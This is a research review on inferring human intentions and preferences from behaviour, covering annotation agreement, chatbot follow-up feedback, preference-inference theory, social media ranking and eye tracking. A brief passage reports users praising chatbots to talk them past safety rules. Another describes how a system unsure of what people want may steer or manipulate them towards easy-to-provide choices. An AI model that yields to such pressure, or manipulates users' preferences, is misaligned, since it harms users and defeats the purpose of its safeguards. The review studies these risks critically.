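A label for intention is somebody's inference, because cameras don't record intentions. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (2024) describes two ways that datasets for self-driving cars handle this. PIE pools viewers' opinions on whether a pedestrian wanted to cross the road, while JAAD assigns an intention to cross to every pedestrian except bystanders. The second method is probably more consistent, but only because deciding whether someone is a bystander is easier than judging whether they wanted to cross.

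The question annotators are asked can also be ambiguous. *PSI* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a general plan to cross the road from an intention to step out in front of a particular car. Two annotators could both read a pedestrian correctly and still disagree because they had different meanings in mind. Jing and colleagues chose the narrower meaning and had 9 to 24 people judge each of 196 encounters frame by frame. They kept the differing answers instead of reducing them to one. The pedestrian's next move can't settle such disagreements, because people don't always do what they intend.

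The most direct evidence on labelling purpose comes from *Do the Details Help the Whole?* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026). It used video from a mobile robot, for which an existing dataset had labelled what people were doing and why they were there. One annotator named the purpose of 89 groups (some of them just one person) without seeing the dataset's label. Kappa between the annotator's labels and the dataset's averaged 0.33 across eight purposes. It was 0.69 for studying or working, 0.66 for eating and 0.61 for commuting, but 0.11 for waiting and for leisure, and −0.03 for discussing. Laptops and food presumably make studying, working and eating easy to see, while someone who is waiting may just be standing there.

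The figures for individual purposes are rough because they come from one annotator and 89 groups. It is also unclear whether the annotator or the dataset was wrong where they disagreed. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5, given the same frames, agreed more with the annotator (0.54) than either did with the dataset (0.31 for the model). Some of the dataset's labels may therefore be mistaken, or depend on something the frames don't show.

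Better action labels wouldn't be enough to identify people's purposes, because two people can stand and talk in the same way while socialising, waiting for a bus or discussing work. Gan and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to predict purposes from the dataset's own action labels and the size of the group. It got every purpose right for only 17% of groups, or 36% when it also had the location.

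A few studies appear to show that purpose is no harder to label than movement. For example:

- Ignat, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *WhyAct*, report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.6 for the reasons behind everyday actions in video diaries. But annotators chose from a menu of reasons, and the researchers had selected clips in which the narration contained words such as "because". In many cases the annotators could simply listen to the explanation.
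- In *SERUM* (2026), five people checked labels that software had given to video frames. By majority vote, 90% of the intention labels were accurate, compared with 86.7% of the activity labels. It is easier to accept a plausible purpose than to arrive at the same one independently, though, and alpha for these accuracy judgements was only 0.40.
- In *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (2019), workers marked the moment when an action started to go wrong, and their answers typically varied by only about half a second. This is a judgement about intention, but a fall or a dropped plate is easy to see. The researchers had also removed videos in which most workers saw no failure.

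So annotators do generally agree less about the purpose of an action than about the movement, but how much less depends heavily on whether the purpose is visible and whether they share a list of options. Without a list, a single action can have several correct purposes. *ViLPAct* (2022) asked workers for two per video, such as "drink a glass of water" and "quench the thirst", and one of the researchers then picked the most reasonable answers. The resulting dataset is tidy, but its final labels depend on one person's judgement.

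Another approach is to collect evidence of intention while the person is acting. *HumanCOIN* (2026) includes recordings of eye movements and brain activity along with video. Its creators say they have not tested whether these signals add anything to the video. Gaze might add nothing if it can be predicted from the scene. Evidence of intention is easier to collect from chatbot users, who often write down what they want.

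### The user's next message

A user who dislikes an answer will often reply to it. Unlike pressing a reaction button, replying is part of getting the task done, so developers can collect this feedback without asking for it. Researchers call it implicit feedback, although much of it is quite explicit. In 2024, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend proposed five types, and later work adds a sixth label for messages that contain no feedback. In the case of the wine-stained jumper, they might look like this:

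| Label | Possible next message |
|---|---|
| Praise | "Great answer, thanks." |
| Rephrasing | "I meant a wool jumper. How do I get wine out of wool?" |
| Pointing out an error | "That's wrong." |
| Pointing out an error with a correction | "That's wrong, hot water shrinks wool." |
| Asking for clarification | "How long should I soak it?" |
| No feedback | "How do I clean leather shoes?" |

All types except praise and "no feedback" count as negative. This is debatable for requests for clarification, because someone who asks how long to soak the jumper may have found the answer incomplete, or may be following it happily and want the next detail.

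*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) applied these labels to every follow-up message in 109 conversations. The conversations came from LMSYS, where people mostly try out and compare models, and WildChat, where people got free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their logs. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half the conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it contained positive, negative or no feedback, and 0.60 on all six labels.

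Kappa rose from 0.70 with two labels to 0.74 with three, although the annotators can't have agreed more often with three. Any two people who match on three labels also match when the positive and negative ones are merged. Kappa can still rise if annotators rarely mistake praise for criticism, because chance agreement is lower with three labels. All three figures are better than the 0.40 to 0.49 for comparisons of chatbot answers before cleaning. But the annotators were the researchers themselves, and nobody asked the users what they had meant.

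GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, did much worse when Liu and colleagues asked it to label the same conversations, using a prompt with worked examples. It correctly judged whether a message contained feedback 41.6% of the time, and it found only 35.9% of the messages that did. The researchers counted feedback in 271 of 327 follow-up messages, so always answering "feedback" would have been right about 83% of the time. With all six labels, the model's accuracy was 49.0%. Newer models may do better, but the researchers used this one's labels for the larger analyses in the study.

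To study praise, Liu and colleagues took samples of 1,000 user messages from each source and scored them for toxicity with an automatic tool. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read examples, they found that users tended to praise the model for answering improper requests that it might have refused. In many of the praised LMSYS exchanges, users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and used praise to encourage it to continue. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were the best written, perhaps because users were thanking the model for good answers to demanding questions. The label "praise" can be accurate in both cases, but a developer would want to reward the model only when users are thanking it for a good answer.

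### Does training on follow-up messages help?

Because praise was suspect, Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints. They took answers that had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write replacements, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint together. They then fine-tuned two small models on the replacements, using 20,000 conversations for each version.

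Using the complaint improved scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions. It lowered scores in all four comparisons on WildBench, where requests are longer and more complex. The largest drop was from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that training a model to guess unstated wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely. A simpler method, which encouraged praised answers and discouraged criticised ones, also had mixed results.

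A language model scored both benchmarks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that such scoring is the real problem, because complaints do improve answers but automatic judges often miss the improvement.

To test this, they needed answers with known faults. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about code and mathematics, with answers from a strong model. Another model then made four faulty versions of each answer, one with cause and effect reversed, one missing a crucial detail, one with a name swapped, and one with a piece of logic flipped. It also wrote a complaint explaining how to fix each error. Two models, one large and one small, tried to improve the 2,000 faulty answers with and without the complaints. A judge that knew the required fix checked whether they had succeeded. A second test used 1,000 real complaints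 from shared chatbot conversations.

The researchers then asked a judge to compare the two revisions without showing it the complaint. The last column below covers only cases in which the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not.

| Test | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
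| Planted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

When the large model revised real answers, the judge preferred the fixed version only about a third of the time, and otherwise chose the unfixed version or called a tie. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more, and the researchers think these changes distracted the judge from the remaining error. The judge also did worse on faults the models couldn't find themselves, which makes sense if both tasks depend on the same missing knowledge.

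A smaller test with planted errors also compared types of complaint. Complaints that explained the fix raised the small model's success rate by 31.6 percentage points, compared with 16.7 points for those that named the problem without the fix and 10.3 for those that said only that the answer was wrong. The distinction between complaints with and without a correction is therefore worth keeping, even though annotators agree less well on the detailed labels.

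When people checked the judge's verdicts on whether a problem had been fixed, agreement was much weaker for real complaints (kappa 0.24) than for planted errors (0.81). The low kappa may be partly because most verdicts went the same way, but the same verdicts determined which cases went into the last column of the table, so the 34% may partly reflect mistakes about which answer was fixed rather than a failure to prefer it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the measure an approximation for real data, because a complaint such as "that's wrong" doesn't contain enough information to check the fix.

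The test is also somewhat circular. The judge assessed whether a revision addressed the complaint, but only one of the two revising models was given the complaint. We would expect any model that follows instructions to do better with it. This is fine for planted errors, because the complaint is correct by design, but a real user can be mistaken or want something that other people don't. An automatic filter classified only 47.9% of the real complaints as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest were like that of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Such complaints are useful for personalising answers but not for general training.

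The tests also provide little evidence about matters of taste. Planted errors clearly worsened 92% of the difficult answers that people checked, but only 59% of the creative writing, so the main results exclude creative writing. Yet creative tasks are among those for which developers most need preference data.

Liu and colleagues' comparisons partly support the criticism of automatic judges. On LMSYS, their scoring model scored the replacement written with the complaint higher only 19% of the time when given just the original request, and 48% of the time when also given the complaint. Hiding the complaint put the feedback version at a disadvantage, but revealing it only made the two versions about even. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers without training a model on them, so their results don't overturn the mixed training results either.

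### Separating complaints from fair complaints

Coding offers a better test of training, because software can check whether the resulting model solves problems. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) collected 125,528 sessions in which senior software engineers at their company used a coding assistant. A language model labelled the engineers' replies across 535,737 rounds. One label recorded whether the reply was positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's work, and another recorded whether that view was fair. For example, a reply would count as negative but unreasonable if the engineer rejected the result even though the assistant had followed its instructions correctly.

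The labelling model had to quote words from the reply as evidence and choose "neutral" when in doubt. After the opening requests, it labelled 76.6% of replies neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Liu and colleagues had found feedback in about 83% of follow-up messages, but their users, tasks and definitions were different. Their scheme counts a request for more detail as negative, while a cautious labeller might well call it neutral. The labelling model was highly confident in 81.8% of its negative labels, but those labels still need to be checked against people's.

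The Qwen Team compared three ways of training on these sessions. Ordinary fine-tuning imitated everything the assistant had done. A second method gave slightly more weight to work that engineers had approved and slightly less to work they had criticised. The third pushed the model away from criticised work. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the model trained with the third method solved 59.8% of problems, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. On an internal test, the figures were 28.1% and 14.8%.

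Simply discarding the criticised work reduced the average score on three repair tests from 41.8% to 37.2%, presumably because an engineer may reject a long piece of work for one fault even when most of it is sound. None of the three methods uses the fairness label in its training formula, so the gains come from what the engineers expressed, whether or not they were right.

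## Why does an accurate record of behaviour not settle what people want?

An app can log clicks and swipes almost without error, so these labels avoid most of the disagreements that arise when annotators describe what people do. But inferring preferences from even a perfect record of actions requires an assumption about how well people's choices serve their goals, and the record can't show whether that assumption is right.

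Suppose a phone's log shows that somebody scrolls through videos at 2 a.m. most nights, although they start work at eight. They may enjoy the videos more than they mind being tired, or they may want to sleep and find it hard to stop. The log is the same in both cases, but a system designed to give people what they want should offer more videos in the first and make stopping easier in the second.

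### Splitting behaviour into goals and ways of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what an ideal observer could work out from behaviour. They describe a person in terms of three things:

- The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score from −1 to 1 for how much the person wants it.
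- The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour. It contains all the person's skills, biases and bad habits.
- The policy, π, is the resulting behaviour, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation.

A reward function R represents what a person wants, and a planner p turns R into a policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the entire policy, which is far more than any log could contain. Watching the person for longer would therefore add nothing, but the observer would still have to work out which planner and reward function produced the policy.

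Their first result is that every reward function fits the observed behaviour, π. Any reward function R can be paired with a planner p that produces π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π. Such a planner may be implausible, but the behaviour doesn't rule it out.

In the 2 a.m. example, the person can scroll or sleep, and always scrolls. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for scrolling | Reward for sleeping | How the person chooses |
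|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Scrolls whatever the rewards are |
| Tempted | −0.2 (0.4 of enjoyment now, minus 0.6 of tiredness tomorrow) | 0 | Counts tomorrow's tiredness at half its weight, so scrolling seems worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three explanations degenerate, even the rational one, which gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does, so no action can count as a mistake.

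The anti-rational explanation is one case of a general construction. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. So for every explanation that fits the behaviour, another fits equally well, in which the person wants the opposite and is as bad at getting it as they are good at getting R in the first.

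More observations help less than we might expect. Suppose the person sets a midnight limit on the app every afternoon and overrides it every night. This seems to favour the temptation explanation, because in the afternoon the enjoyment and the tiredness are both in the future. The person therefore halves both, and scrolling seems worth 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. But the rational explanation still fits if we add a reward for setting limits, and so does its mirror image.

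A system that picks the wrong explanation can do a lot of damage. Regret is the gap between the best result possible under a reward function and the result the system achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum possible. Since behaviour is compatible with every reward function, this one could be the person's.

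### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Their argument has three steps:

1. A program that contains a fitting planner and reward function can produce the behaviour by running one on the other. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
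2. The degenerate pairs need only a few extra lines of code on top of the behaviour. The rational pair, for example, adds "score 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else" and "take the highest score". These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing. So simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

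They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible explanation would have to include the size of every bias. For example, Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are biased. When Slovic and Tversky asked about a well-known puzzle involving gambles, people gave different answers about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

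The result depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program, but the designer would then have supplied the answer. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other odd combinations to meet that requirement.

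Nobody seriously believes that the person at 2 a.m. is trying to be as unhappy as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we reject this explanation because of what we already assume about people, not because of anything in the log. They call such beliefs normative assumptions. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. A developer has to decide which ones to build into the system.

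### Assuming or learning how people choose

The most common assumption is noisy rationality. Under this assumption, people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βV), where V is the action's value to the person and β is how reliably they choose well. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Noisy rationality rules out the anti-rational explanation, because β is positive. If the person scrolls on 27 nights out of 30 and β is 1, the estimated gap in value is ln(27/3), or about 2.2, in favour of scrolling.

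Temptation is a systematic error, so a year of logs from someone who stays up scrolling would only strengthen the system's inference that they prefer scrolling, even if they would rather sleep. Armstrong and Mindermann note that noisy rationality, which treats mistakes as random, fits some human data well but leads to wrong conclusions when people repeat the same kind of mistake.

Another approach is to learn the bias from tasks with known goals. Researchers could pay somebody to play a planning game with a known reward function, and treat any consistent departure from the best strategy as evidence of how that person plans. They could then use this evidence to infer the person's goals elsewhere. If the game showed that the person counts tomorrow's harms at half their weight, we could correct our estimate of the 2 a.m. choice's value from 0.1 to −0.2. However, this assumes that people plan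 the same way in both settings, and somebody who plays carefully at noon may be much more impulsive at 2 a.m.

Experiments have had some success when researchers specified the type of bias in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Hula and colleagues estimated how far ahead people plan, and how impulsive they are, in simple economic games. A more flexible method starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try, but it still assumes that people are close to noisily rational. They also warn that a wrong model of what people want can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

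A known bias can even make behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person standing near a hole, with one reward above them and another below. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer learns nothing about their preference from the move. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer. But this helps only if the observer already knows that the person is an optimist.

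The observer could also look at how the person reached the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding to call his bet. She may want to win money and think she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and infer from his confidence that he has the better cards. She calls either way, but her decision depends on her cards in the first case and on Bob's manner in the second. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see which case applied, provided we knew what its variables stood for, but with people it is more practical to ask.

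### What people engage with and what they say they want

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, and stated preferences, which people report. Social media feeds mostly rely on revealed preferences, ranking posts by engagement (logged activity such as clicks, replies and viewing time). Two studies of Twitter (now X) compared the results of this ranking with what users said.

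In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like them. The latest tweets already reflect whom people chose to follow, so differences between the two sets show what the algorithm adds.

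Tweets picked by the algorithm expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger (a standard deviation measures how much the ratings typically vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers felt angrier but also slightly happier after reading the algorithm's choices.

When people were asked whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones shown, the engagement algorithm's choices scored slightly higher overall than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but its political tweets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, which makes it look like the one they prefer.

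The study covered a single moment for each participant, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. It also can't show which record is right when the two differ. People may be drawn into political arguments they would rather avoid, or they may enjoy them and not like to admit it.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 US users of X in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, instead of about individual posts. A language model trained on human annotations labelled the values expressed in posts. The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the values with the values' ranking in the posts, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

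The average correlation was 0.302 for posts from accounts that people followed, and −0.150 for the values that the algorithm amplified when choosing among those posts. The algorithm favoured posts expressing tradition, security and obedience to rules, and demoted those expressing caring and concern for others. Participants thought that the feed matched their values better than it did.

To find out why, Epstein and colleagues looked at what people did with posts over the following 24 hours.

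| Average correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification by the algorithm | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Liking | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reposting | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Replying | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did. Although replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, X's published code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If each reply counted 27 times and every other kind of engagement counted once, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight. The researchers suggest that people reply to posts that annoy them, the algorithm shows them more such posts, and they reply again.

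The evidence for this loop is fairly thin. The engagement analysis covers 961 actions by 149 people, so if 6.8% were replies, there were only about 65. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. A second, preregistered study again found that amplification ran against Democrats' values (−0.199), but the figure for Republicans was slightly positive (0.037). Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overstates the result by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since the figures for likes and reposts suggest the opposite. Values also differ from preferences about what to read, because someone who cares little about tradition may still want to follow a debate about it.

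X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has supported part of the explanation, saying that predicted replies were the largest reason people saw enraging posts (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). Bier also said that X had since multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that this cut enraging posts by an order of magnitude. If he is right, replies became a more useful signal once the algorithm took account of who people were replying to.

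Inferring what people want from their behaviour is harder when the system doing the inferring also influences that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. They also show that a system unsure of what people want can have an incentive to steer them towards something easy to provide. If it assigns even a small probability to people truly wanting whatever they have been led to choose, it may expect to do better by steering them.

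### The case for trusting behaviour

What people say they want can also be misleading. As Milli and colleagues acknowledge, economists have often given priority to revealed preferences because stated preferences may not predict what people do. Someone can say they want more documentaries without giving up an evening to watch one. Survey answers can also reflect what people think the researcher wants to hear, or how they would like to see themselves.

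In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) describe how one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, when Netflix sent out DVDs by post, and returned it unwatched four months later. A system that relied on stated preferences would have kept recommending films like it. But the same person did eventually watch the film, on a 15-hour flight, so the order may have reflected a real preference that lost out whenever something easier was available.

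Ranking by stated preference has side effects too. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets that each participant had rated and selected the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side as Twitter's did. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about the two sides.

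This is a reason to be careful about ranking by stated preference, but it doesn't show that people's answers were inaccurate. They may really want to see less from their opponents, though whether a feed should give them that is a separate question. The result may also depend on the small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. On Facebook, Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern for race and religion, where engagement ranking favoured people's own group and stated preferences reduced that tendency.

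Ranking by general values raises a similar worry. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let users set the weight of each value in their feeds. The resulting order was almost unrelated to the engagement ranking. The average Kendall's tau was 0.06, so the two rankings put about 53% of pairs of posts in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues treat this as evidence that current feeds don't reflect users' values, but errors in labelling the values would also bring the correlation closer to zero. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds based on values could become echo chambers.

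Most critics of engagement ranking want to combine evidence from behaviour with what people say they want. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers about individual posts can make users more likely to stay with a service. So what people say may match their behaviour over several months better than it matches their next click.

### Separating value from temptation

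Anwar and colleagues describe three of the explanations economists give for why people choose things they later say they didn't want. In the first, people give extra weight to immediate benefits, so their preferences change as the moment of choice approaches. In the second, by Thaler and Shefrin, a far-sighted self competes with a short-sighted one. In the third, Gul and Pesendorfer treat temptation as a property of the option, separate from its value.

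Anwar and colleagues' own model gives each item two scores for each user. Enrichment, u, is what the person gets out of the item, and temptation, v, is its immediate pull. People choose the item with the highest value of

λ_C u + (1 − λ_C) v,

where λ_C is the weight they give to enrichment when choosing. Ratings follow the same formula, but with a different weight, λ_F. The central assumption is that λ_F is greater than λ_C, because people think more carefully when rating something than when choosing it.

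For example, suppose a documentary has u = 8 and v = 2, and a set of funny clips has u = 3 and v = 9. The weight on u is 0.25 when the person chooses and 0.75 when they rate, and the rest of the weight goes to v. The documentary scores 3.5 for choice and the clips score 7.5, so the person watches the clips. But they would rate the documentary higher, at 6.5 compared with 4.5. If we know the weights, we can calculate u and v from the choice and rating scores.

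The result depends on the assumption about the weights. If we swap them, the same scores imply that the documentary has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8. Choices would then show what people value, while ratings would show what appeals to them superficially. A defender of revealed preference might say this about people who rate worthy films highly to look cultured. The data fit both versions equally well, so the assumption that ratings are more thoughtful is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

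The model also takes account of what people would do if they weren't using the platform. The best item to recommend is the one with the highest value of

P(chosen) × u(item) + (1 − P(chosen)) × u(alternative).

Suppose the alternative at 2 a.m. is sleep, which has an enrichment of 8. Recommending funny clips, with an enrichment of 3 and a 90% chance of being chosen, gives an expected enrichment of 3.5. Recommending a dry lecture, with an enrichment of 5 and a 20% chance of being chosen, gives 7.4. The system should recommend the lecture, mainly because the person will probably ignore it and go to bed.

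Anwar and colleagues tested this rule in a simulation with 1,000 users and 250 items. The rule produced more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, pure enrichment or pure temptation, even when it had to estimate u and v from past choices and ratings. When the platform's items were better for people than the alternatives, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings, because highly rated items were often too dull to keep users from something worse.

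The simulated users followed the model's formulas and its assumption about the weights, so these results show only that the method can recover a bias when people behave as the model assumes. Another test used real film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, which does not record what users had chosen between, so the researchers simulated the clicks. They also assumed temptation had no effect on ratings. Neither test shows whether the method would leave real people better off.

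### Anchoring engagement to one behaviour

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, proposed a way to use plentiful engagement data without treating every click as approval. They start from one behaviour whose meaning seems clear, called the anchor, and use it to infer what the others mean. At Twitter they chose the "See less often" button on notifications, and assumed that nobody presses it on something they value. They rejected likes as an anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

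As a simplified example, suppose that users value half of their notifications, never press "See less often" on those, and press it on 2% of notifications overall. They must then press it on 4% of the notifications they don't value. If the rate is only 0.4% among notifications that led to a reply, which is a tenth of 4%, then about a tenth of these notifications were unwanted, and a reply implies a 90% chance that the user valued the notification. If the rate among clicked notifications is 1.4%, a click implies a 65% chance.

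The full method requires three assumptions about the anchor:

- People press the button at different rates for things they value and things they don't, whatever else they have done.
- Pressing it doesn't cause any of the other recorded behaviours.
- Once somebody has pressed it, the actions that led up to it reveal nothing more about whether they valued the item.

The example also assumes that people are equally likely to press the button on an unwanted notification whether or not they clicked on it first. In practice, people often click to find out what a notification is about, then decide they don't want it. If this raised the rate of button presses on clicked notifications to 3%, the same calculation would give only a 25% chance that users valued a notification they clicked. At 5%, it would give an impossible −25%. When Milli, Belli and Hardt treated all the behaviours as unrelated apart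 from their link to value, almost all the estimates were negative.

They therefore drew a network showing which behaviours lead to which others, and fitted it to three days of data from millions of users. The table shows the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given each behaviour. The assumed probability with no information is 0.5.

| Behaviour | Ignoring that clicking or opening can lead to "See less often" | Allowing for it |
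|---|---|---|
| Clicking in the notifications tab | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opening from the phone's home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watching a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Following a link | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.570 | 0.932 |

The network also captures differences that a fixed weight for each behaviour would miss. A long session after opening a notification from the home screen implies a probability of 0.906, but after clicking one inside the app it implies only 0.641. That makes sense, because someone already in the app might have stayed anyway.

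The calculation's estimate of how often people click on things they value is especially rough. The researchers compared notifications sent at random with those an algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others. They call this a heuristic and point out that an algorithm designed to attract clicks may increase clicks without increasing value to users.

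There is also little evidence yet that the estimates are valid. Milli, Belli and Hardt checked that the estimates ranked the behaviours in a plausible order, but they had added the link from clicking and opening to the button because an earlier version gave implausible results. They suggest comparing the estimates with survey answers and checking whether complaints rise when a platform uses the estimates, but they report neither test.

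The high score for replies is particularly concerning. A user angry about a post may reply to it and never press "See less often", perhaps because they want the argument. The model would treat that reply as strong evidence that they valued the post, but Epstein and colleagues found that replies matched people's values less well than likes or reposts did. The two results are compatible because the high score is based on notifications that people didn't reject, whereas Epstein and colleagues looked at people's values in life. But replies might well score much lower with a different anchor, such as whether people say they want to see more tweets like this one.

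## Does what people look at show what they value?

Clicks and replies are hard to interpret partly because logs don't show what people noticed before they acted. Records of attention provide some of that information. They predict people's choices somewhat better than chance, but a long look can mean that someone likes an answer, can't follow it or can't decide. Attention is therefore more useful as evidence of how people reached a judgement than as a training target.

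### Recording attention

An eye tracker films the eyes, and software estimates where on the screen they are pointing. The basic unit is the fixation, a pause on one spot that typically lasts 200 to 300 milliseconds. People take in most of what they see during these pauses. Adding up the lengths of all the fixations on a word or picture gives the total time spent looking at it.

*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of 0.76 degrees for a laboratory eye tracker, or about 8 millimetres at a viewing distance of 60 centimetres. That is accurate enough to tell which of two pictures somebody is looking at, but often not which line of text. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) describe a common fault called vertical drift, in which the tracker places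 a fixation on the line above or below the correct one. Their software moved a fixation back to the previous line if the gaze seemed to jump to another line but further to the right. A better tracker wouldn't solve every problem, because people's eyes can land on something irrelevant while their minds wander (*GazeSummary*, 2026).

Webcams are cheaper but less accurate. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used them in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* to record online workers reading chatbot answers. They required only 70% calibration accuracy, to allow for different cameras, but still dropped 24 of the 83 workers after checking their gaze data and written summaries.

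Viewing time is the simplest measure. Software can log how long an item stays on the screen almost without error, but the log doesn't show whether anyone was looking. A more deliberate method is to have annotators draw a box around the part of a picture that mattered, or highlight the words that did. This avoids tracking errors but takes extra work, and people may not know what influenced them. Researchers can measure agreement by overlap, as they do for the timing of actions. This measure is strict, since two boxes of the same size overlap by only 67% if one is a fifth of a width to the side.

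People's eye movements are similar in some ways but differ a lot. Chang and colleagues found that readers' eyes moved back and forth irregularly, and that readers differed sharply from one another. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tracked people as they answered questions about charts, counted objects and searched pictures. Predicting one half of the gaze data from the other gave a score of 1.97 bits per fixation. This means the prediction made the actual fixations about four times as likely, on average, as a guess that people look everywhere equally.

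### Position and clicks in search results

The classic evidence that attention and clicks depend on position comes from web search. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) asked students to answer ten questions using Google. They obtained usable eye-tracking data from 29 students in a first study and 16 in a second. In the second study, some students saw results with the top two swapped or the whole list reversed, without being told. Other people judged how relevant each result looked.

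The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first much more. The first was usually better, but that explains only part of the difference. In the normal and swapped lists, when the judges thought the first result was more relevant, students clicked only the first in 34 cases and only the second in two. When the judges preferred the second, students still clicked only the first in 15 cases and only the second in nine. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, because people seem to rely on the search engine's ranking.

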